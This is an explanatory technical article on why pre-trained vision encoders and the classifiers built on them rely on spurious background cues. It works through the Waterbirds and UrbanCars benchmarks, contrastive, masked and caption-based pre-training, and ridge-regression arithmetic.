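# Why pre-trained vision models rely on background cues that mislead a downstream classifier

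## Pre-trained features, downstream labels and spurious cues

A pre-trained vision model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of images so that other people can reuse it for their own tasks. Someone who wants to sort bird photographs or satellite images rarely has enough labelled pictures to train a network from scratch, and starting from a pre-trained model usually gives much better results. But the resulting classifier often depends on the scene around an object as well as the object itself, and its accuracy drops when the object appears in an unusual place.

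The textbook case is a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, so the ground predicts the label almost as well as the animal does. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe how the model tends to label a cow as a camel when the cow stands against a yellow background.

### Encoders and embeddings

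People reuse the encoder of a pre-trained model, which turns an image into a fixed-length list of numbers called the embedding. ResNet-50, an older network that still appears in most experiments on this subject, produces 2,048 numbers per image, and ViT-B/16, a mid-sized vision transformer, produces 768. A feature is information that a simple formula can extract from the whole list, even if no single number means anything by itself. For example, "water in the scene" is a feature of the embedding if some weighted sum of the numbers is high for images with water and low for images without it.

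Pre-training sets the encoder's weights by training it on a task such as naming the main object in each photograph of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The task can also be to match photographs with their captions or, without any labels, to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same picture. It need not involve the downstream label, which is the label a later user wants to predict.

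Embeddings made in this way carry a lot of information about objects and scenes. *DINOv3* (2025) presents an encoder with about seven billion weights, trained on images without labels. Simple linear classifiers on its embeddings reach 92.4% accuracy on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and 81.1% on SUN, a set of scenes. Smaller encoders also capture scene information. In *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026), six of them score between 53% and 56% on Places, which has hundreds of scene categories and where guessing would score under 1%. So an encoder that separates a gull from a tern also separates a lake from a forest, which is what a user who wants to label scenes needs.

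### Three ways to reuse an encoder

Of the ways to adapt a pre-trained encoder to a downstream task, a linear probe takes the least compute. The user leaves the encoder frozen, computes an embedding e(x) for each labelled image x, and fits one linear classifier on those embeddings. The classifier computes a score w_k · e(x) + b_k for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. Only the weights w_k and the offsets b_k come from the downstream data, so a probe can reweight the features in the embedding but cannot add new ones. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe the method as widely used, and with current encoders it is hard to beat. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on DINOv3 embeddings reaches 83.1% on a standard set of eleven tasks with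 eight labelled images per class, which matches the best few-shot results from earlier work.

In fine-tuning, the user puts a new classifier on top of the encoder and trains both on the downstream images, so the features themselves can change. This takes more computation than training the classifier alone and gives the downstream data more influence.

Zero-shot classification uses no downstream training. It needs a model with an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar embeddings. The user writes a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and the model assigns each image to the description with the closest embedding. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, which made this approach common, and compared zero-shot CLIP with linear probes on 27 datasets. The procedure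 has changed little since. *LeVLJEPA* (2026), for example, keeps both encoders frozen, puts each class name into one fixed sentence, and fits no classifier.

The possible sources of a classifier's dependence on the background vary with how the pre-trained model is used. If a linear probe depends on the background, the encoder must have supplied the background feature, and the probe must have learned to give it weight from the downstream data. With a fine-tuned model, either pre-training or fine-tuning could have produced the feature. A zero-shot classifier has no downstream training data, so any dependence on the background must come from pre-training or the wording of the descriptions.

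### What makes a cue spurious

A core cue is a property that defines the label. For "waterbird", the core cues are the bird's bill, feet and body shape. A spurious cue predicts the label in the training data without defining it, so the correlation can fail in other data. A background cue is any cue from the scene around the object, and whether it is spurious depends on the label. Water is a core cue for "lake scene" but a spurious one for "waterbird", even when the pixels, the encoder and the feature are identical.

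Machine-learning researchers use "spurious" more loosely than this. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) stays close to that sense, treating a spurious feature as one that predicts the label but has no causal relation to it. Bell and Wang read 65 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few used a causal definition. Most used practical criteria: whether the correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held on new data, whether a person would use it, or whether it caused harm.

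The causal definition also covers correlations that nobody would want to remove. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide, which one could predict fairly well from the brightness of the night because the moon affects both. Backgrounds can also be useful evidence. Ducks spend much of their time on water, so a blurred shape on a lake is probably a waterbird. Relying on the lake becomes a mistake when birds and scenes go together less often in the user's images than they did in training, or when the unusual cases are the important ones.

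To measure the effect of a spurious cue, researchers divide the images into groups that share both a label and a value of the cue, such as all landbirds on water. Groups that follow the usual pairing of label and cue are called majority groups, and those that break it are called minority groups. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, requires in its formal definition that the same attribute occur with more than one label.

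### Waterbirds

Most work on background cues has used one artificial dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of the CUB photographs and pasting them onto scenes from Places. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

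| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a rule that uses only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

Papers disagree on the training counts. Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the smallest group as 56 waterbirds on land, and the tables in *SAGE* (2026) and *SwordBench* (2026) agree with them. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists the groups in the reverse order, with 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021) has the same swap.

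A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. Always answering "landbird" would be right on 76.8%. Land predicts the label more reliably than water because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Of the 3,554 training images with land, 98% show a landbird, while 85% of the 1,241 with water show a waterbird. The background is most misleading for the 56 waterbirds on land, where landbirds outnumber them by about 62 to 1.

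### Worst-group accuracy

Suppose a classifier gets all of those 56 training images wrong and every other one right. Its average accuracy is 4,739 / 4,795, or 98.8%. Failing completely on one kind of image lowers its accuracy by only 1.2 points, which is easy to mistake for ordinary error.

Worst-group accuracy makes the failure visible. It is the accuracy within each group, computed separately, of which one reports the lowest:

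worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct answers in g ÷ images in g)

The classifier that fails on all 56 and the rule that uses only the background both score 0% by this measure, although the rule's average is 95%.

A fair estimate needs enough images in the rare groups, so Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the test set. This gives 642 waterbirds on land, where a 5% share would have given about 64. To get an average, they weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training set. This weighting is why published averages on Waterbirds look so high. Without it, a classifier that used only the background would score 50% on the test images.

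Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with the usual objective of minimising average error, under several settings. With standard settings and long training, it reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% in the worst group. A strong penalty on large weights gave 95.7% and 21.3%. A single pass through the training images gave 93.8% and 6.7%, close to what classifying by background alone would achieve. Across these runs, average accuracy varied by less than four points, while worst-group accuracy varied by more than fifty. The long-trained network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but that accuracy did not carry over to new waterbirds on land.

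Worst-group accuracy is sensitive to the training recipe, so a single result should not be treated as a fixed property of a model. Across eight combinations of ordinary training settings, Kirichenko and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies from 24.1% to 76.5%, while average accuracy ranged only from 94.4% to 98.1%.

The Waterbirds dataset also has faults. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some of the Places scenes already contained birds before another was pasted in, and that some landbirds are labeled as waterbirds because their species names are similar. With both problems corrected, ordinary training reached 80.8% accuracy in the worst group, compared with the 60% published by Sagawa and colleagues. The corrections may not explain the whole increase, since Izmailov and colleagues got 68.8% and Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9% without them. Still, some of what looks like background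 reliance on Waterbirds is probably label error.

According to *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), the repair method that does best on Waterbirds comes second to last on NICO++, another benchmark for spurious cues. Waterbirds is therefore a poor basis for ranking repair methods. It is still useful for working out a mechanism, because its makers controlled the background of every image, but claims about ordinary photographs need other evidence, such as results on ImageNet-9, a test set with altered backgrounds.

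### A bird in the embedding, water in the answer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network could learn to tell the birds apart and still misclassify them when the background conflicted with the bird. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, then tested it on the ordinary test images and on versions with plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary images and 93.7% on the grey ones, not far below the 95.5% of a network trained on grey-background birds. When they repeated the experiment after removing every training image in which bird and background were mismatched, worst-group accuracy fell to 38.4% on the ordinary images but was still 94% on the grey ones.

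Foreground objects can mislead networks too, so networks don't simply prefer backgrounds. The same researchers trained the network to name the scene instead of the bird, which made the bird the spurious cue. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% when the usual 5% of training images broke the pairing of bird and scene, and 36.1% when none did, though the network scored about 93% on scenes with no bird in them.

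Pre-training is not clearly the cause either. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same architecture on Waterbirds from random weights, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, compared with 74.9% for the pre-trained version. A network trained only on the dataset's 4,795 images apparently learns little about birds that it can apply to new ones.

In the fine-tuned network, the measured score for a class on a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the scene alone. When the bird and scene favor different labels, the larger contribution determines the prediction. This is why Kirichenko and colleagues could try last-layer retraining, which replaces only the final linear classifier, using data in which the background doesn't predict the label. The sum doesn't explain why the water contributes so much when the embedding already holds enough information about the bird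 to get the label right.

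## Why pre-training teaches a model about backgrounds

Pre-training adjusts an encoder's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training task. On ordinary photographs, an encoder that represents the background usually gets a lower loss than one that doesn't, even though the common tasks include no instruction either to learn about backgrounds or to ignore them.

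### Class labels that come with scenes

A network trained on labelled photographs, such as those in ImageNet, assigns a probability to each class. Its loss on an image is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the correct class. The average loss can't fall below the uncertainty about the label that remains once the encoder's features are known. A new feature lowers this limit if it carries information about the label that the other features lack.

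The Waterbirds training counts show how much a background can help a classifier. A classifier that uses only the frequency of each kind of bird has an average loss of 0.78 bits per image. If it also uses the background, the loss drops to 0.24 bits, even without any information from the bird itself. The background would add nothing for a network that already recognised every bird perfectly, but no network starts out that way. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* that spurious features are often easier to learn and tend to appear early in training. Later in training, the background still helps with images where the object is small, blurred or half-hidden.

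A network trained on ImageNet can learn to recognize an object by something that merely accompanies it. Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, probably because they come from carton factories' web pages. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) added a similar watermark to every image in the ImageNet validation set. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with labels fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The watermark isn't part of the carton, just as a pasture isn't part of a cow, but the training loss is the same whichever cue produced the right answer.

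### Two crops of one photograph

Contrastive learning needs no labels. For each photograph, the training program makes two altered copies, called views, by cropping a random region, sometimes flipping it, and changing its colours. The encoder learns to give the two views similar embeddings and to keep those embeddings apart from the embeddings of other photographs' views. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) reports that the crops typically cover between 20% and 100% of the image.

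A common loss for this is InfoNCE. For photograph i in a batch of K photographs, it is

loss_i = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z′_i)/τ) ÷ Σ_j exp(sim(z_i, z′_j)/τ) ]

Here z_i and z′_i are the embeddings of the two views, usually after they pass through a small extra network that users later discard. The sum runs over all K photographs, including i. sim measures the similarity of two embeddings, usually as the cosine of the angle between them, and τ is a small constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count.

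Suppose one crop of a photograph of a gull on a lake shows the gull's head, and another shows a wingtip and a lot of water. In this example, with invented numbers, features of the bird alone give the two crops a similarity of 0.5, and crops of other photographs have a similarity of 0.2 to the first crop. With 256 photographs and τ = 0.1, the loss is 2.62. Adding a feature for "lake" raises the similarity of the two crops by 0.3. It also raises the first crop's similarity to crops of other lake photographs by 0.3, which partly offsets the benefit, but with 25 of those photographs in the batch the loss still falls to 1.03. A feature specific to this lake in this light, which no other photograph shares, would instead lower the loss to 0.49. The loss falls in any such example as long as most of the other photographs show something else.

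von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a general version of this. They divide the factors behind an image into "content", which the alterations leave unchanged, and "style", which the alterations may change. Under their assumptions, contrastive training recovers the content and separates it from the style. The alterations alone decide what counts as content, whatever a person might care about in the picture. Cropping and recolouring don't move a gull from a lake to a forest, so the type of scene mostly counts as content.

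If one crop of a photograph shows a zebra and the other shows the grassland next to it, contrastive training pulls their embeddings together. Mo, Kang and colleagues (2021) call the result scene bias in *Object-aware Contrastive Learning for Debiased Scene Representation*. Purushwalkam and Gupta describe an indoor photograph whose crops show a couch, a dining table, a refrigerator and a window. Training would give all of these similar embeddings, making the objects hard to tell apart. They argue that the method nevertheless works on ImageNet because most of its photographs centre on one object, so two crops usually show parts of the same thing. If they are right, the amount of scene bias depends on the training photographs as well as the loss.

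Cropping also tends to damage evidence about the object more than about the scene. A small crop can lose a bird's bill and feet, while a small piece of a lake still looks like a lake. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, tested this by training classifiers to tell two groups of images apart and then running them on altered images. The error rate estimates how often an alteration makes an image from one group look like it belongs to the other. On all four datasets they measured, alterations caused confusion between classes more often than between values of the spurious cue.

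Their simplified model shows what this does to the embedding. It has four groups of equal size, which one can think of as the four Waterbirds groups. Let s be the strength of the connection that alterations create between images with the same scene and different kinds of bird, and c the strength for images with the same kind of bird and different scenes. Let r be the strength for images alike in both and d for images alike in neither. The encoder then spreads the images along a scene axis and a bird axis, whose sizes are

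scene: √(r + s − c − d)  bird: √(r + c − s − d)

The scene axis is longer whenever s is greater than c, even though every bird appears equally often on every background. This fits Hamidieh and colleagues' finding that resampling real pre-training data to balance the groups did not consistently improve the features. The pairs seem to matter more than group balance. For instance, the method in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes pairs that share an object and differ in background.

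*CASTing Your Model* (2020) reports that adding an object-localisation step to contrastive training made the features less reliant on background correlations.

### Filling in hidden patches

Masked-image pre-training divides each photograph into small squares, hides a random selection, and trains the model to restore them. In the version that *Context Matters* (2025) describes, the encoder receives only the visible patches and a second network, the decoder, predicts the colours of the hidden ones. The loss is the average squared error over the hidden patches:

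loss = (1/N) Σ over hidden patches i of ‖predicted patch_i − true patch_i‖²

Because the hidden patches are chosen at random, each region of the image appears among them in proportion to its area. If a bird fills a fifth of the photograph, about four-fifths of the hidden patches show background, and the model must identify the kind of background to fill them in. In *SimMIM* (2021), the model could still detect an object from the remaining traces when more than 90% of it was hidden, but it filled the gap with background texture when the object was hidden completely.

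The background probably contributes less to the loss than its area suggests. A patch of calm water adds little error once the model predicts its colour correctly, and *Hard Patches Mining for Masked Image Modeling* (2023) finds that the patches with the highest error tend to be the most discriminative parts of an image. A training method could mask those patches on purpose, but *Free-ATM* (2023) warns that a model trained only on difficult patches may focus on the foreground and represent the rest of the image poorly. Its method therefore starts with random masks and gradually shifts towards the difficult regions.

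The information most useful for restoring pixels also differs from the information most useful for recognising objects. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) split small ImageNet-style photographs into components by how much of the variation in pixel values each explains. A classifier reached 45% accuracy using the components that explain 90% of the variation, but 55% using low-variation components that explain only 20%. Their autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then restore it, learned the high-variation components first.

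Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how well the best features for reconstruction serve classification. These features worked well for images without backgrounds, even when the embedding had only a fifth as many numbers as the image. They worked much less well for realistic photographs. The datasets also differed in resolution and number of classes, so the background accounts for only part of that difference.

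### Captions that mention the setting

CLIP and its successors use a contrastive loss in which the caption replaces the second crop. If a batch contains "a duck on a pond" and "a duck on a lawn", the encoder has to represent the background to match each photograph to its caption, because both show a duck. The scene is therefore part of the target, rather than indirect evidence about it as with class labels.

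*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) finds that the text encoders in such models treat a description much like a bag of words, so its embedding is close to a sum of parts. If a caption mentions a duck and a pond, its embedding is roughly t_duck + t_pond, and its similarity to an image embedding z is roughly z · t_duck + z · t_pond. An image embedding therefore matches the caption better if it has a component for the pond as well as one for the duck.

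Captioned web images also contain accidental associations between objects and unrelated visual features. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a huge collection of such images used to train some CLIP models. Adding the watermark raised zero-shot accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points, depending on the model.

### Why scenes are worth learning

People also use a scene to judge which objects are in it, and the scene is usually informative. In experiments the psychologist Stephen Palmer published in 1975, people identified a briefly shown object more accurately if they had first seen a scene where it belonged, such as a kitchen before a loaf of bread. In the early 2000s, the computer-vision researcher Antonio Torralba built systems that used the overall appearance of a scene to predict which objects it contained and where to look for them.

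The people who pre-train an encoder also don't know which labels later users will choose, so they can't tell whether water will be a core cue or a spurious one.

### Background features without any correlation

So far the background has been useful for the training task. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that a network can pick up background features even when they are useless for it. They prove this for a small network and artificial data, where each input has the form

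x = Σ over core features of y·z_j·m_j + Σ over background features of z_j·m_j

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each m_j is a fixed direction at right angles to all the others, and each z_j is a random strength between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the label. Core features change sign with the label and so predict it perfectly, while background features have the same distribution in both classes and so give no information about the label.

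The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Starting from random weights, each of many units drifts towards one class, until it is active for nearly all images of that class and almost none of the other. Training changes a unit's weights only on images for which the unit is active. Its weight on background feature j therefore moves in proportion to the average of

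z_j × (1 if the unit is active, 0 if not) × (+1 for the unit's own class, −1 for the other)

If the unit were equally active for both classes, the positive and negative terms would cancel. If it is instead active for 95% of its own class and 5% of the other, z_j averages 0.5, and activity is independent of z_j, then the terms average ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) × 0.5 = 0.225, so the weight grows. A unit for waterbirds would in effect add up whatever appears in pictures of waterbirds, including things that are just as common in pictures of landbirds.

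Zhang and colleagues prove that the total weight on background features becomes comparable to the weight on core features, up to logarithmic factors. Error on the training distribution still goes to nearly zero. But it stays large on test data with negative background strengths, because the unfamiliar background lowers the units' weighted sums and can switch units off, which also loses their evidence about the object. A network without the ReLU step doesn't behave this way because the terms cancel again.

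The two explanations predict different mistakes. Under the correlation account, water pushes the answer towards "waterbird", and breaking the pairing in the training data means water no longer helps predict the label. Under feature contamination, an unfamiliar scene weakens the evidence for the bird itself, even if the training set was perfectly balanced. But the proof assumes that background strengths are positive on average in training. If they averaged zero, the expression above would be close to zero once a unit had come to respond mainly to one class.

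The evidence from real networks is suggestive. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks, starting from random weights, to reproduce the embeddings of pre-trained encoders such as CLIP. On familiar data, linear probes did about as well on the copies as on the originals. But on shifted versions of ImageNet, the copies closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals, and they did even worse on wildlife-camera images. Correlations already present in the original embeddings should have hurt both about equally, so something in the training of the copies must explain the difference. That may not be contamination, because a copy could match the original poorly on unfamiliar images for other reasons. More direct support comes from a test in which the researchers added red borders, unrelated to the label, to small photographs. The features a network learned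 from these photographs showed clear differences in colour.

The theory covers training from scratch, and pre-training on varied images may have a different effect. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training keeps the uncorrelated features but arranges them linearly, so that they interfere less with the others. In a test by Kirichenko and colleagues, a pre-trained and fine-tuned network still recognised birds well against a grey background, which fits this conjecture.

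### Reading bird and background from the same embedding

Darbinyan and colleagues tested whether frozen embeddings of the Waterbirds images contain information about both the bird and the background. They used three encoders: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, a larger network called RegNetY, and DINOv2, which trained without labels. Separate linear classifiers could predict the type of bird and the background well from the embeddings. None of the encoders had trained on Waterbirds, so the background information was present before any training on the downstream task.

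The researchers also looked for where the embedding stores background information. For each number in the embedding, they calculated how strongly it responded to pixels on the bird and to pixels around the bird. Keeping only the 100 most bird-related of ResNet-50's 2,048 numbers raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%, so some of the numbers mostly carry background. The researchers found no such division in DINOv2, where dropping the numbers that seemed most related to the background made the results worse. A linear classifier could still read the background from DINOv2's full embedding, but that information was spread across numbers that also described the bird.

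Keeping only the 20 directions along which the ResNet-50 embeddings vary most didn't isolate the bird either, and worst-group accuracy fell to 51.3%. The background evidently accounts for a good part of the main variation between these images.

### An object part plus a scene part

In some encoders the two kinds of information combine almost by addition. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, onto random scenes from Places, making 300,000 composites. They computed an embedding for the object alone (v_a), the scene alone (v_b) and the composite (v_ab), scaled each to length 1, and calculated

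S = cosine similarity between v_ab and v_a + v_b

A score of 1 would mean the composite's embedding points in the same direction as the sum. Squaring the score gives the approximate share of the composite's squared length that lies along that direction.

| Encoder | Pre-training | S | Share along the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 0.91 | 83% |
| CLIP | Captions | 0.82 | 67% |
| ImageNet-21K | Class labels, larger set | 0.75 | 56% |
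| MAE | Hidden patches | 0.73 | 53% |
| ImageNet-1K | Class labels | 0.72 | 52% |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 0.66 | 44% |

These scores are for mid-sized vision transformers, and larger ones gave nearly the same results. Caption-trained encoders score highest, as expected if they learn to match captions whose embeddings are themselves close to sums. Their scores are probably somewhat inflated, because natural images occupy a narrow cone in these embedding spaces, so even unrelated images have fairly similar embeddings. But another test by Zaazou and Thomas also suggests that the embeddings have a separable scene part. When they averaged the embeddings of one object over more and more random backgrounds, the average moved closer to the text embedding of the object and away from those of the backgrounds.

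An encoder with a low score can still represent the scene. DINOv2 has the lowest score in the table, yet Darbinyan and colleagues could read the background from it with a linear classifier. Its score is low because its object and scene information is less neatly separated.

When features add in the embedding, their contributions also add in a linear classifier's score. If v_ab is proportional to v_a + v_b, then w · v_ab is proportional to w · v_a + w · v_b, so the scene makes its own contribution to the score whatever the object is. Kirichenko and colleagues measured this kind of sum in their fine-tuned network.

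### How far apart vehicles and backgrounds lie

The size of the scene part also matters, and UrbanCars can be used to compare it with the object part. Li and colleagues built this dataset by pasting cars onto scenes from Places and adding a second object to the right of each car. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. Urban backgrounds include alleys and crosswalks, and country backgrounds include forest and field roads. Urban second objects include fireplugs and stop signs, and country ones include cows and horses.

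In the training set, the background and the second object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. The supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports 4,000 training images per class, so only about ten images in each class have both cues wrong.

Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, measured distances between UrbanCars images in the embeddings of a large frozen CLIP encoder:

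| Pair of images | Mean cosine similarity | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, same background | 0.630 | 0.740 |
| Same class, different background | 0.589 | 0.822 |
| Different class, same background | 0.584 | 0.832 |

The embeddings have length 1, so each squared distance is 2 − 2 × similarity. Changing the background lowers the similarity by 0.041, and changing the class lowers it by 0.046. With this encoder, moving a sedan from an alley to a forest road lowers the similarity nearly as much as replacing the sedan with a truck.

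Changing the vehicle class or the type of background has a small effect compared with everything else that varies. Two images of the same class on the same type of background have a squared distance of 0.740, because the cars, colours and particular places differ. If we treat the embedding as a sum of independent parts with similar spread, the increases in squared distance imply that the average embeddings of the two vehicle classes are about 0.30 apart, and those of the two types of background about 0.29 apart.

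Even the small advantage of the vehicle may be partly due to the second object. Mertia and colleagues describe the pairs by class and background only. If the second object was free to vary, it would have differed in about 90% of the pairs from different classes, and some of the 0.046 would come from differences between second objects, such as a fireplug and a cow.

When a classifier labels an image by its closest neighbours or by the nearest class average, background differences affect the distances it uses almost as much as class differences do. An urban car on a field road can therefore easily land among the country cars. A linear classifier can ignore the background by giving that direction a weight of zero. But the background and class directions are almost the same size in the embedding, and both separate the classes well in the training images.

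The problem is worse among the images that are hardest to tell apart. Of the 16 million pairs of training images from different classes, 18.1% share a background type, a second-object type or both. Among the 986 most similar pairs, Mertia and colleagues found that 94.8% did. Nearly half of those pairs shared both cues, compared with 0.9% of all pairs. Any boundary between urban and country cars has to separate these similar images, and when two of them share a cue, that cue usually appears with the opposite class for one of the two.

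## Why a classifier on frozen features gives weight to the background

A linear probe could give the background a weight of zero, but training favours small weights as well as reliable cues. A cue that varies a lot from image to image needs only a small weight to change the prediction.

### A classifier with two inputs

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. The shape coordinate x₁ equals the label y, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, with both equally common. The background coordinate x₂ is +3 for water and −3 for land, and its sign agrees with y in 95% of images. Ridge regression computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and chooses the weights that minimise

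average of (y − w₁x₁ − w₂x₂)² + λ(w₁² + w₂²)

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers, so without a penalty the classifier tends to fit chance patterns in the training images.

The average of x₁² is 1 and the average of x₂² is 9. The averages of x₁x₂ and x₂y are both 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

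(1 + λ)w₁ + 2.7w₂ = 1

2.7w₁ + (9 + λ)w₂ = 2.7

With λ = 1, the solution is w₁ = 2.71/12.71 ≈ 0.213 and w₂ = 2.70/12.71 ≈ 0.212. A majority image scores 0.213 + 3 × 0.212 ≈ 0.85 times y. A minority image scores 0.213 − 3 × 0.212 ≈ −0.42 times y, which has the wrong sign, so the classifier gets every minority image wrong even though one of its two inputs is the correct answer.

| Setting | Shape weight | Background weight | Majority score (times y) | Minority score (times y) |
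|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background size 3, penalty 1 | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.85 | −0.42 |
| Background size 1, penalty 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Background size 3, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Shrinking the background coordinate to size 1 doesn't change how well it predicts the label, but the classifier now gets every image right. Removing the penalty also fixes the problem, and the background weight drops to exactly zero.

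The classifier relies on the background because the larger background coordinate needs a smaller weight to change the score by the same amount, which adds less to the penalty. Adding 1 to the score takes a weight of 1 on the shape coordinate, which adds 1 to the penalty, but a weight of only 1/3 on the background coordinate, which adds 1/9. A classifier that used shape alone, with a weight of 0.5, would be right on every image and have a total loss of 0.50. Training instead leads to the solution that fails on all minority images, because its total loss is only 0.21. With a penalty strength of 1, the trained classifier misclassifies the minority images once the background coordinate is larger than about 1.19. With a background coordinate of size 3, it misclassifies them once the penalty strength exceeds about 0.24.

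### Directions with high variance

The same thing happens in embeddings with many coordinates, where no single coordinate stands for the background. The effect then depends on the variance of the embedding along each direction. In the example, the direction of greatest variance lies close to the background axis and has a variance of 9.83, while the direction perpendicular to it has a variance of 0.17.

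Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised solution along each direction by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance in that direction. The unpenalised solution has a background weight of zero only because the first direction's contribution of +0.280 cancels the second's contribution of −0.280. With λ = 1, ridge regression keeps 91% of the first contribution and 15% of the second, so the background weight becomes 0.280 × (0.91 − 0.15) ≈ 0.21.

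Stopping training early has a similar effect even without a penalty. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares ridge regression with gradient descent, which starts from zero weights and improves them in small steps. After training time t (the number of steps times the step size), gradient descent has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−ts) of the least-squares solution along a direction with variance s, so it fits high-variance directions first. In the two-input example, the score at t = 0.5 is already 0.92y for majority images but still −0.60y for minority images. Minority scores only get the right sign after about t = 3.2, so stopping when the average loss levels off could easily be too soon.

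In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) theoretically analyze ridge regression with many coordinates. They imagine replacing the object in an image with an unrelated one while keeping the background, and measure how strongly the model's score still varies with the original label. Without a ridge penalty, this dependence is zero on average. It grows as the penalty increases, then falls once the penalty is strong enough to shrink all the scores. Their upper bound on the dependence also grows with the largest variance of the background in any direction.

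In a test on small photographs of boats and trucks, researchers evened out the variance of the background pixels to different degrees before fitting a regression. The regression depended less on the background as the variance became more even.

Users normally choose a penalty by trying several and keeping the one that does best on held-out images from the same source as the training images, but this doesn't solve the problem. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough data and some conditions on the features, this penalty lies in a range where background dependence is above zero and still rising. Background cues can improve accuracy on these held-out images, since blue water helps to identify a boat as long as the test boats are also on blue water.

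### Fitting every training image

In the two-input example, removing the penalty removes the background weight. Real probes usually have many more inputs, and many of them minimise a logistic loss, which keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. If a linear classifier can separate the training classes perfectly, gradient descent on this loss approaches the max-margin classifier even without a penalty. That is the classifier with the smallest weights that still gives every training image a score of at least 1 in the right direction:

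minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i (w · x_i) ≥ 1 for every image i

If the embedding contained only the shape and background coordinates, this classifier would use shape alone, because it must classify the minority images correctly. But a real embedding also records incidental details of each image, and a classifier can use those to memorise the minority images.

To see the effect, take 100 images, five of them in the minority, and give each image an extra coordinate of size 10 that is zero for all the others. If shape and background together give image i a score of m_i in the right direction, its extra coordinate must supply the missing 1 − m_i. This takes a weight of (1 − m_i)/10 and adds (1 − m_i)²/100 to ‖w‖². The max-margin classifier therefore minimises

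w₁² + w₂² + (1/100) Σ_i (1 − m_i)²

With 100 images, the last term is the average squared error, so this is the ridge problem with a penalty of 1. The weights are again 0.213 and 0.212. The classifier now gets all 100 training images right, but it has memorised no detail of a new minority image, so it misclassifies that image with a score of −0.42 times y. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in a Waterbirds network trained for a long time.

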